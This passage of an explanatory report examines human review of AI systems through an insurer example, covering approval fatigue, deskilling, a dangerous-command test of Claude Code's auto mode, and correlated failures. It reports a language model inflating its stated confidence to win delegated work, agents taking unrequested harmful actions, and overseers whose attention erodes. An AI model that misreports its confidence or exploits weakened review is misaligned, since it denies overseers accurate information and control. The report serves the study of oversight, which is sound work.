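The insurer's system is right on 99% of claims. With the same catch rate and a target of 99.5%, the insurer would have to review 769 of its 1,000 daily claims, spending about $3,850 to prevent errors worth $750. Meeting a target can thus require far more review than a cost calculation would justify. However, this formula holds only if people pick claims at random. If they review just the 100 complicated claims from the first example, which contain 8.2 of the ten errors, they catch 5.3 errors and meet the target.

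Azevedo has a formula for that choice too, which puts the most weight on tasks that the system gets right about 75% of the time. This makes sense as advice on where to send reviewers, because they rarely find an error in a very good system's output, and most of a very poor system's output needs redoing. But the paper defines the same quantity as the amount of work the system may handle, so a task the system gets right 99% of the time would receive less than a third of the weight of one it gets right 75% of the time. It is hard to see why a deployer would want that.

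The paper's warning about *masking* is more useful. When people correct a system's errors, the finished work makes the system look better than it is. In one worked example, the system is right 67% of the time and the corrected output is right 90% of the time. A manager who sees only the second figure may cut back on review, and the errors will then return. In the simulations, rules that relied on corrected quality gave the system 36% too much authority. Deployers can avoid this by recording the system's original output before anyone changes it. An insurer needs the same record to estimate h. Azevedo tested the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions and on a reconstructed software workflow.

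### Whether mixing people and AI helps

All these calculations assume that dividing the work well between a person and an AI system beats leaving everything to the better of the two. The evidence for this is mixed and predates today's agents. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI outperformed people. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

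Agarwal and co-authors (2023) found something similar when radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. Agarwal and co-authors concluded that it would usually be better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to have a radiologist decide with the AI's help.

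Chow's rule does this too. But in most of the pooled experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion on every case and then decided, so the disappointing average result is weak evidence against deferral. Tomašev and colleagues cite studies in which an AI passed work to people, and call that approach promising. As systems improve, the AI alone will presumably be better on more tasks. If the older pattern holds, letting people overrule it on every case would make the average result on those tasks worse.

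### When the system's stated confidence is wrong

To apply Chow's rule, a deployer needs p for each case, and often gets it from the system itself or from past records. Small errors in p matter when the threshold is high. In Pal and Bhattacharya's simulation, at the looser limit, the agent's expected accuracy on the steps it took alone was 67.5%, but its actual accuracy was 63.7%. If p were overstated by the same amount for a claim exactly at the insurer's 96.7% threshold, the system would have a 7% chance of getting the claim wrong. Leaving it to the system would then cost more than $10 on average, twice the price of a review.

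If a system is overconfident by a constant amount, the deployer can raise the threshold. A system that sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers is much harder to correct for. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows how incentives can produce such a system. In its model, a user can do a task herself or pay an agent a fee to do it. The agent gets the fee even if it fails, so it gains from exaggerating its confidence, although it may lose the user's trust when it fails. The user should delegate when the chance of success exceeds 1 − (e − f)/r, where e is the cost of doing the task herself, f is the fee and r is the value of success. With e = $5, r = $150 and no fee, the threshold is 96.7%, the same as the insurer's.

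Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate without losing her trust.

They then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In a second test, the model had to estimate its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It overstated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when asked directly and by about 19 in the game. Its stated confidence was 0.285 higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones when asked directly, but only 0.139 higher in the game. Among answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 86.8% were correct when it was asked directly and 74.0% in the game.

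They calculate that the exaggeration in the first test eliminates 68% of what the user could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Most of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerates, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. These figures come from a test of one model with an explicit incentive to win work, and a formula stood in for the user. Still, an insurer that pays its vendor for each claim settled without human involvement creates a similar incentive, at least for the vendor.

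The insurer can test the stated confidence by reviewing a random sample of the claims it would otherwise leave to the system. Reviewing 20 claims a day costs $100, and after 50 days the insurer would have checked 1,000. If the system had given all of them 98% confidence, there should be about 20 errors, and 100 errors would show that it was right only about 90% of the time. The insurer needs a new sample after each update to the model.

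## How well people catch errors when they only check

An insurer that reviews a sample of claims learns how often its system makes mistakes only if the reviewers notice them. The share they catch depends on how rare errors are, how many cases a reviewer has already approved that day and how well she still knows the work. How heavily a deployer relies on the system affects all three. Most of the calculations above assumed that reviewers catch all errors or a fixed share of them.

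### Why checking gets worse

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem among operators of industrial processes. Automation leaves the operator to monitor the process and take over if something goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires understanding the process. People keep both by doing the work, which the operator no longer does. Bainbridge writes that after enough monitoring, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one".

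Suppose a claims handler used to decide claims herself and now checks the proposals of a system that is right 99% of the time. In 200 proposals, about two will be wrong. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it.

Approving then becomes a habit, because it is almost always the right answer. A handler who approved all 200 claims unread would be right about 198 times and would finish much earlier than a colleague who read them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up on reviewing what their agents did because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. This is usually called *approval fatigue*. It could be why experienced users of Claude Code let more sessions run without manual approval, though they may instead trust the agent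 more.

Unlike approval fatigue, which stops people from reading, automation bias affects people who do read. A handler who sees a proposed payout of $7,200 before forming her own view is more likely to find that amount reasonable. The earlier experiment with radiologists showed that the bias is not universal.

The handler also sees less of each claim than when she decided it herself. With coding agents, a reviewer may see too little to judge an action, however careful they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but does not show the code inside the script. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents it analyses. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave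 them too little information. Some harm can be seen only by looking at several actions together. The conventional approval screen that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses as its baseline leaves out the agent's earlier actions, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the next one would complete a forbidden workflow.

Over months, the handler may also forget what an odd claim looks like, because she no longer phones plumbers or reads policies from start to finish. Yet the claims that still need her are the difficult ones. *The Ironies of Automation* (Human Factors 101, 2020) quotes Bainbridge's point that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, and adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling.

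### A test with one dangerous command

Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) describes a large test of approval. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

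The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the rest of the table follows from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked the command** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

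If every command had needed approval from both a human and auto mode, 943 commands would have been stopped, only six more than with auto mode alone.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

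The testers also had little at stake, because they were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose own database is in danger will probably read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

More importantly, the test measures only how many dangerous commands a reviewer blocks, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same test. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result when it announced that, a week later, auto mode would become the default for several subscription plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

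Anthropic supports the test with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and a model graded the harm. The two groups of sessions may have involved different work, or the safety systems may have flagged one group more readily.

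People did much better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved actions one by one refused about 60% of those that went beyond what the agent should have done, approving 96 of 238. This analysis was exploratory, and the actions differed from those in Anthropic's test. Each of the 34 participants also saw seven overreaching actions, so bad actions were far more common than in Anthropic's test. The gap is what one would expect if rarity makes reviewers careless, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

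### Questions that people do judge

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most prompts are for harmless commands. But the same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently do not approve everything they are shown.

A plan is easier to judge than a single action because it describes what the agent intends to do in terms of the user's own goal. Users also review plans less often, and a plan gives them something to disagree with. An insurance claims handler may have no opinion on whether the agent should open a particular file, but she will probably have one on a plan to settle a water damage claim without asking how old the pipe was. The difference between reviewing actions and reviewing plans resembles the one between the approver and the consultant in the five-role scale.

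The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, however. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want more detail, and plans may contain more faults than single commands. A good plan can also go wrong during execution, so an insurer that reviewed only plans wouldn't notice if the agent skipped the pipe check it had agreed to.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways in which agents depart from what their users expect. The users considered the more severe failures harder to notice. Those who had experienced a particular failure rated it as more noticeable than those who hadn't, which suggests that reviewers can learn what to look for. These findings are based on users' opinions rather than measurements of what they noticed.

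### When more review catches fewer errors

If each review makes the next one less careful, sending more cases to human reviewers can reduce the number of errors they catch. In the earlier example, reviewers with a catch rate of 65% caught 5.3 of the day's ten errors by checking only the 100 complicated claims. If reviewing all 1,000 claims lowers the catch rate to 50%, they catch five errors and do ten times as much work.

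Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates human review of coding agents' actions. A program gives each of 125 actions a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, who makes no mistakes on the first C reviews. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A low threshold sends her more actions than she can review reliably, while a high one lets dangerous actions through without review.

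| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two thirds. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, and Turan acknowledges that it follows directly from the assumption about fatigue. Nobody fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer never recovers from fatigue, although a real one could take a break or hand over to a colleague. Turan's labels come from one person, and three reviewers simulated by a language model agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

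Anthropic's test makes the assumption of declining attention more plausible, but its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on, whereas the simulation assumes that reviewers start out perfect. The simulation also doesn't justify reviewing only a few actions, since even the most easily tired reviewer did best when reviewing 64% of them. The advice to review fewer actions depends on having a system that can rank them by risk. If an insurer can't tell which claims are complicated, reviewing fewer of them may just mean missing more errors.

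### Evidence on lost skill

A rested reviewer may still miss errors if she has lost the skill to recognise them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect these growths. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after.

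The 19 doctors were very experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

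Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the study had no comparison group that never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. According to the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

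In the same months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it have lost some of their skill. But a change in the patients could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question the word "deskilling" in a letter about the study. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this *skill reallocation*, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

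A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
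| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but afterwards they showed no clear benefit or loss of skill. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small change.

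The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear some time after people stop using AI. That would be good news for training, but less so for human backup, because handlers who take over when an insurer's system fails were using it until shortly before, which is closer to the Polish situation.

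### Two long-run outcomes

Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens when people adjust their reliance over years. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, address this with a mathematical model. Let θ be a person's skill and A the AI's skill, both between 0 and 1, and let d be the share of tasks she leaves to the AI. Skill and delegation change over time as follows:

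change in θ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − d)(1 − θ) − Δdθ]

change in d = κd(1 − d)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − A)²].

In the first equation, practice raises her skill and delegation lowers it, and Δ sets how fast unused skill decays. In the second, she delegates more when the AI performs better than she does and less when it performs worse, and how quickly she adjusts depends on κ.

Unless she starts exactly on the boundary, she either becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or delegates everything and loses her skill. For a handler who is exactly as good as the AI, with A = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the boundary is at one third. She ends up fully skilled if she starts by leaving 30% of claims to the AI, but with no skill at all if she starts by leaving it 40%. Relying on the AI can improve her results at first and still leave them worse in the long run than if she had never used it. A better AI makes the low-skill outcome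 more likely, because more starting points lead to it.

If the insurer fixed the share of claims left to the AI at 20%, instead of letting her adjust it, her skill would settle at 0.67 wherever it started. In the model, then, a rule that reserves some claims for people keeps her skill from falling to zero, though it doesn't prevent all loss of skill.

Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate their model to human behaviour, so the one-third boundary can't be applied to real claims handlers. They also assume that practice eventually makes a person perfect, and so better than the AI. If an AI outperforms even the best handlers, delegating everything to it may give better results on ordinary days. The loss of skill would then matter mainly on days when the AI fails.

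### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work that reliable oversight requires. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, careless approvals will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely.

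Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they come up. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that people rarely study explanations in detail and that no interface can prevent fatigue in long sessions. A third is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current regulations still require oversight.

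The argument is stronger on attention than on skill, where the Norwegian trial found no lasting harm and the evidence on coding agents is largely self-reported. The slogan also combines fatigue and loss of skill, which have different remedies. A handler who is tired after 50 approvals may recover after a break, but one who has forgotten how to assess water damage needs practice.

Another objection is that asking people to approve each command may be the wrong use of their attention. In Anthropic's test, an automated reviewer caught 89% of dangerous commands, while people caught 14%. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this objection, since their remedies include automated checks of anything that doesn't require judgement. However, an automated reviewer may make the same errors as the system it reviews.

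They also propose that deployers measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. An insurer could mix 50 wrong proposals into a month's reviews, provided it removed them before anyone got paid. The catch rate could be lower without the planted errors, because they make errors more common and reviewers who know about them might read more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

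### The catch rate in the cost model

The earlier formula for the best share of claims to leave unreviewed assumed perfect reviewers. Let q now stand for the catch rate. A reviewed claim still causes an expected harm of (1 − q)h, so the cost per claim becomes

T(a) = c(1 − a) + (1 − q)h(1 − a) + ha(1 + ba),

which is lowest at

a* = (c − qh)/(2bh).

The result changes only in the numerator, where qh replaces h because a review now prevents just a share q of the harm. The effect is considerable for the insurer, with c = $5, h = $1.50 and b = 1.5.

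| Catch rate | Best share of claims to leave unreviewed | Daily saving compared with no review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | $111 |
| 65% | 89% | $25 |
| 50% | 94% | $7 |
| One third or less | 100% | $0 |

If reviewers catch 50% of errors, the best level of review saves the insurer $7 a day on 1,000 claims. Any amount of human review costs more than it saves when reviewers catch less than a third of errors, and Anthropic's testers caught well under a third.

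Even this is probably too favourable to review, because in the formula errors spread from unreviewed claims but not from reviewed claims where the reviewer missed the error. With h at $4, the formula would therefore give 58% as the best share of claims to review even if reviewers caught nothing. If missed errors spread like any others, the share of claims without an effective check is u = 1 − q(1 − a), and the cost is c(1 − a) + hu(1 + bu). Review then saves money only if q is above c/(h(1 + 2b)), which is 83% for the insurer.

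These thresholds depend on the error rate. On a day when a bad update makes every decision wrong, h is $150, and a 1% catch rate is enough to make review worthwhile. Routine reviews can also reveal that such a day has begun. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, 20 reviews that day have a 95% chance of exposing at least one, after which the insurer can stop the system. The chance is lower if the same misleading detail fools the reviewer every time.

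The model also leaves out the value of what people learn from reviewing. Handlers who read claims closely stay in practice, and their corrections show the insurer which claims the system gets wrong. An insurer that stopped all review because review saved only $7 a day would lose both benefits, along with its means of noticing a rise in the error rate.

Cursory checking also fails to provide accountability. A customer who loses her home insurance may want a person who can explain the decision and change it, and the law sometimes entitles her to one. A signature from a handler who approves 200 claims a day without reading them gives her very little of this, and it may leave the handler with the blame for an error they had no real chance to catch.

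## How dependence on a shared system makes failures coincide

How well an insurer copes when its AI system fails depends partly on how many other insurers' systems fail on the same day. Suppose again that each of a hundred insurers' systems has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, one system fails per day, whether or not the failures are connected. But the chance that all hundred fail on the same day can be anything from practically zero to 1%, depending on how closely the failures are connected.

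### Independent failures and common causes

If a hundred systems each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and their failures are independent, the chance that none fails that day is 0.99^100, or 37%. On most other days, one or two fail.

Most real groups of deployers probably fall somewhere between independence and the single shared system of the earlier example. Reliability engineers often describe such cases with the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It assumes that a fixed share β of each unit's failures has a common cause, while the rest are the unit's own. If λ is a unit's failure rate, then

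λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

With β at 10%, each insurer's 1% chance of a bad day is about 0.9% from its own faults and 0.1% from the common cause. The common cause strikes on one day in 1,000, or about once every 2.7 years, and when it does, all hundred insurers fail together.

| | Independent failures | A tenth of failures common | One shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average failures a day** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
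| **Days without any failure** | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| **Ten or more fail together** | Once in 36,000 years | Once in 2.7 years | Once in 100 days |
| **All 100 fail together** | Practically never | Once in 2.7 years | Once in 100 days |

Telling the first two columns apart might take several years of records from the whole industry, because joint failures are so rare.

Common causes also limit how much a backup system helps. If an insurer keeps a second system in reserve, both are down on one day in 10,000 if they fail independently, but on one day in 925 if β is 10%. Adding a third system would improve this only to one day in 999, compared with one in a million if all three failed independently. Rausand and Lundteigen make the same point about safety equipment, where the common-cause term is the same for two units as for three.

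Engineers often estimate β with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions and gives values from 0.5% to 10%, depending on the equipment and the precautions taken. For the hundred insurers, that range would mean a joint failure every 55 years at best and every 2.7 years at worst. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of its questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary.

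These values are for industrial safety equipment, and there is no obvious reason they should hold for AI. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) had to work around a lack of data for estimating such parameters even for the software in digital control systems. The 10% used here is therefore only an illustration.

The model also assumes that a common cause stops every unit, whereas a fault at one of several providers stops only that provider's customers.

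### The effective number of systems

To use the beta-factor model, someone has to sort failures by cause, but the correlation r between two systems' errors can be calculated using only a record of when each one failed. This correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems always err together. In the example with β at 10%, r is also about 0.1.

Suppose there are N systems, and each one's error varies around its average with variance s². To find the variance of their average error, add up the N variances and the covariance rs² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, then divide by N². *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes through these steps for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a system fails. The result is

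variance of the average = (1 − r)s²/N + rs².

The first term shrinks as N grows, because individual errors increasingly cancel out. The second term doesn't contain N, so adding systems can't reduce it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls this term a floor.

The same formula gives the *effective number* of independent systems, meaning the number of independent systems whose average would vary just as much:

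effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

For a hundred systems with a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Number of systems | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| **100** | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| **1,000** | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| **Upper limit (1/r)** | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the upper limit in the last row. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes a hundred systems equivalent to about fifty independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the formula to estimate that a panel of nine AI models provides only about two independent votes.

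The effective number measures how much the average varies, but it is little help in predicting how bad the worst day will be. Suppose the hundred insurers form ten groups of ten, and each group shares a system that fails independently of the others. The effective number is 10, the same as in a beta-factor model with β of about 9%. In the beta-factor model, all hundred insurers fail together about once in three years, whereas with ten separate groups this practically never happens. Anyone planning emergency staffing needs to know which pattern applies, and r alone doesn't show it.

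### Cases that are hard for every system

Systems can also fail together even if they share no components. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) studies a method in which several teams separately write the same program and the versions vote on each output. The method relies on the versions making different mistakes.

Let θ be the share of all the versions that teams might write that fail on a particular input. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². If p is the average of θ over all inputs, then on a random input

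P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

If two versions each fail with probability p and their failures are independent, both fail with probability p². This holds only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) explains that the versions fail independently on any given input. The dependence arises because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input was probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

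The simple and complicated claims from the earlier cost example show how large the effect is. Suppose an insurer has a second, separately built system check every claim, and both systems have the same error rates.

| Type of claim | Share of claims | Each system is wrong | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | 90% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| **Complicated** | 10% | 8.2% | 0.67% |
| **All claims** | 100% | 1% | 0.068% |

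If the errors were independent, both systems would be wrong on 0.01% of claims. An insurer with 1,000 claims a day would then expect both to be wrong on one claim every ten days, but the actual number is about seven. The second system is still useful because it is right on 93% of the claims that the first gets wrong. If every system were wrong on the same 1% of claims, the second would catch none of the first one's errors.

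Eckhardt and Lee calculated how coincident failures affect majority voting among software versions. They assumed that each version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000 and that no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. In their model, keeping the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

Adding systems to a majority vote can make it less accurate. If 60% of the available systems misread a certain date format, one system chosen at random gets a claim with that format wrong 60% of the time. A majority vote of three randomly chosen systems gets it wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of nine gets it wrong 73% of the time.

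Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they chose their figures for illustration. Knight and Leveson later found the coincident failures that the model predicted among 27 independently written programs. Popov and Littlewood consider the model mainly conceptual because its parameters are hard to estimate.

In a later extension by Littlewood and Miller, teams have to use different methods. If claims that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose half of all claims are handwritten and half are typed. One system gets 2% of the handwritten claims wrong, another gets 2% of the typed claims wrong, and neither makes any other errors. Each is wrong on 1% of all claims, but they are never wrong on the same one.

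The same reasoning applies to a system and whoever checks it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. If claims handlers miss 60% of the system's own errors but 35% of planted ones, the ratio is 1.7, and a catch rate measured with planted errors would overstate how many of the system's own errors they catch. Ghanem notes that people who read the machine's verdict before forming a view are no longer independent of it.

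Hard cases can also arrive together. If a storm makes half of all claims complicated, the error rate in the example rises from 1% to 4.2% at every insurer, even if no two insurers use the same software.

### Where a common cause can enter

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the *root cause* of a joint failure from the *coupling factor*, the shared property that makes several units vulnerable to that cause. If an update makes a shared model misread dates, the update is the root cause and the shared model is the coupling factor. AI systems can be coupled at several layers, and coupling at each layer leaves different signs.

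| Shared layer | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider's servers** | A data centre loses power | Requests fail at the same moment for customers of that data centre, whichever model they use. Copies of the model that run elsewhere keep working. |
| **Model weights** (the numbers a model learns in training) | An updated model treats valid policies as lapsed | Every insurer with that version gets the same wrong answers to the same test claims. Going back to the old version corrects them. |
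| **Training data** | Many web pages explain a legal rule wrongly | Models from different providers make the same mistake, and going back to an older version often doesn't help. |
| **Software libraries** | A program that reads scanned documents drops the last page | Errors occur wherever that program is in use, whatever the model. Giving the model the full text corrects them. |
| **Shared inputs** | A weather service reports the wrong rainfall | Systems that have only this source in common go wrong together, and so do people who rely on it. Correct figures solve the problem. |

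An insurer can often find the layer at fault by rerunning the same claims and changing one thing at a time, such as the model version or the source of the weather data. It has to compare results with others to find out whether they have the same fault. Training data is the hardest layer to check because deployers rarely know what a model learned from. Ghanem proposes that providers disclose how far their data overlap, or that testers plant recognisable markers in public sources and check which models have learned them.

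Changing vendors separates only some of the layers. Ghanem points out that models from two vendors can still share much of their training data. The two vendors may also rent the same data centre.

Some common causes act over time. Rausand and Lundteigen also include failures that develop over a period of increased stress. If all the insurers take repair prices from a list that nobody updates, their payouts will gradually become too low, with no sudden drop on any one day.

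Failures can also spread without a common cause. When one provider goes down, its customers may switch to a rival and overload it. Engineers call this a *cascading failure*. The failures come one after another, and the second provider would have kept working if the first had not failed.

### When correlation does harm

As in the earlier example, correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures. If each bad day costs an insurer $150,000, the hundred insurers together lose an average of $150,000 a day whether or not their failures are correlated.

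Simultaneous failures raise the average total loss if damage grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose there are enough temporary claims handlers to help ten insurers at once. An insurer that gets help loses $150,000, and one that doesn't loses $1 million. With independent failures, the average total loss stays at $150,000 a day, because more than ten insurers almost never fail together. If a tenth of failures hit all the insurers at once, it rises to $226,500. With one shared system it is $915,000, even though the average number of failures is the same.

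A shared system can still be the better choice if it fails less often. In this example, its average loss falls below that of the independent systems if it has a bad day less than once in 610 days, rather than once in 100. The insurers would then lose less on average, but they would still lose $91.5 million on any day the system failed, which some of them might not survive.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* simulates a market in which traders' actions add up in this way. Some of the traders are AIs that all use one model, and the rest buy and sell at random. With accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of AI traders grew. The simulation then gave all the AI traders commentary claiming that the true value was 25–30% lower than the figure they saw. When all the traders were AI, the pricing error reached five to seven times its baseline.

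Acting alike helped when the information was right and did harm when it was wrong. However, the commentary also instructed the AI traders to use the lower value, so the result partly reflects how readily they follow instructions. The simulation did not include traders misled in different directions, so it can't separate the effect of false information from the effect of everyone receiving the same false information.

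Correlated errors also do harm when people need a second chance elsewhere. Suppose a million people who qualify for cover each apply to three insurers, and each insurer's system wrongly refuses 1% of them. There are 30,000 wrong refusals in total, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, about one person is refused by all three insurers. If the systems are built separately but find the same cases easy or hard, as in the claims example, about 55 people are refused by all three. If the insurers all use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, 10,000 people are refused by all three.

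The effect reverses when a task needs several systems to work at once. If a car accident involves three insurers and nobody gets paid until all three have decided, independent systems delay payment on about 3% of days, compared with 1% for a shared system.

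## How alike the errors of today's AI models are

An insurer worried about faults in its claims system can buy a second system from another company. The more often the two systems are wrong about the same claims, the less this helps. Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when they hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently.

### Programs written by students

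For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. All 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because using the same set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

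The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs eight programs failed together, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, at the 99% confidence level.

Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single program failed on average on about 700 of every million inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. Voting made failures about 17 times rarer, but it would have made them several hundred times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

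The critics, mostly researchers who had promoted the method, argued that a stricter development process would have prevented the shared failures. Knight and Leveson reply that the critics never tested their own programs for independence. A NASA-led group ran such a test on 20 programs developed much as the critics recommended, and also found that failures coincided. Some of the students' programs failed on the same input because of different faults in unrelated parts of the code.

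### The same program written by AI

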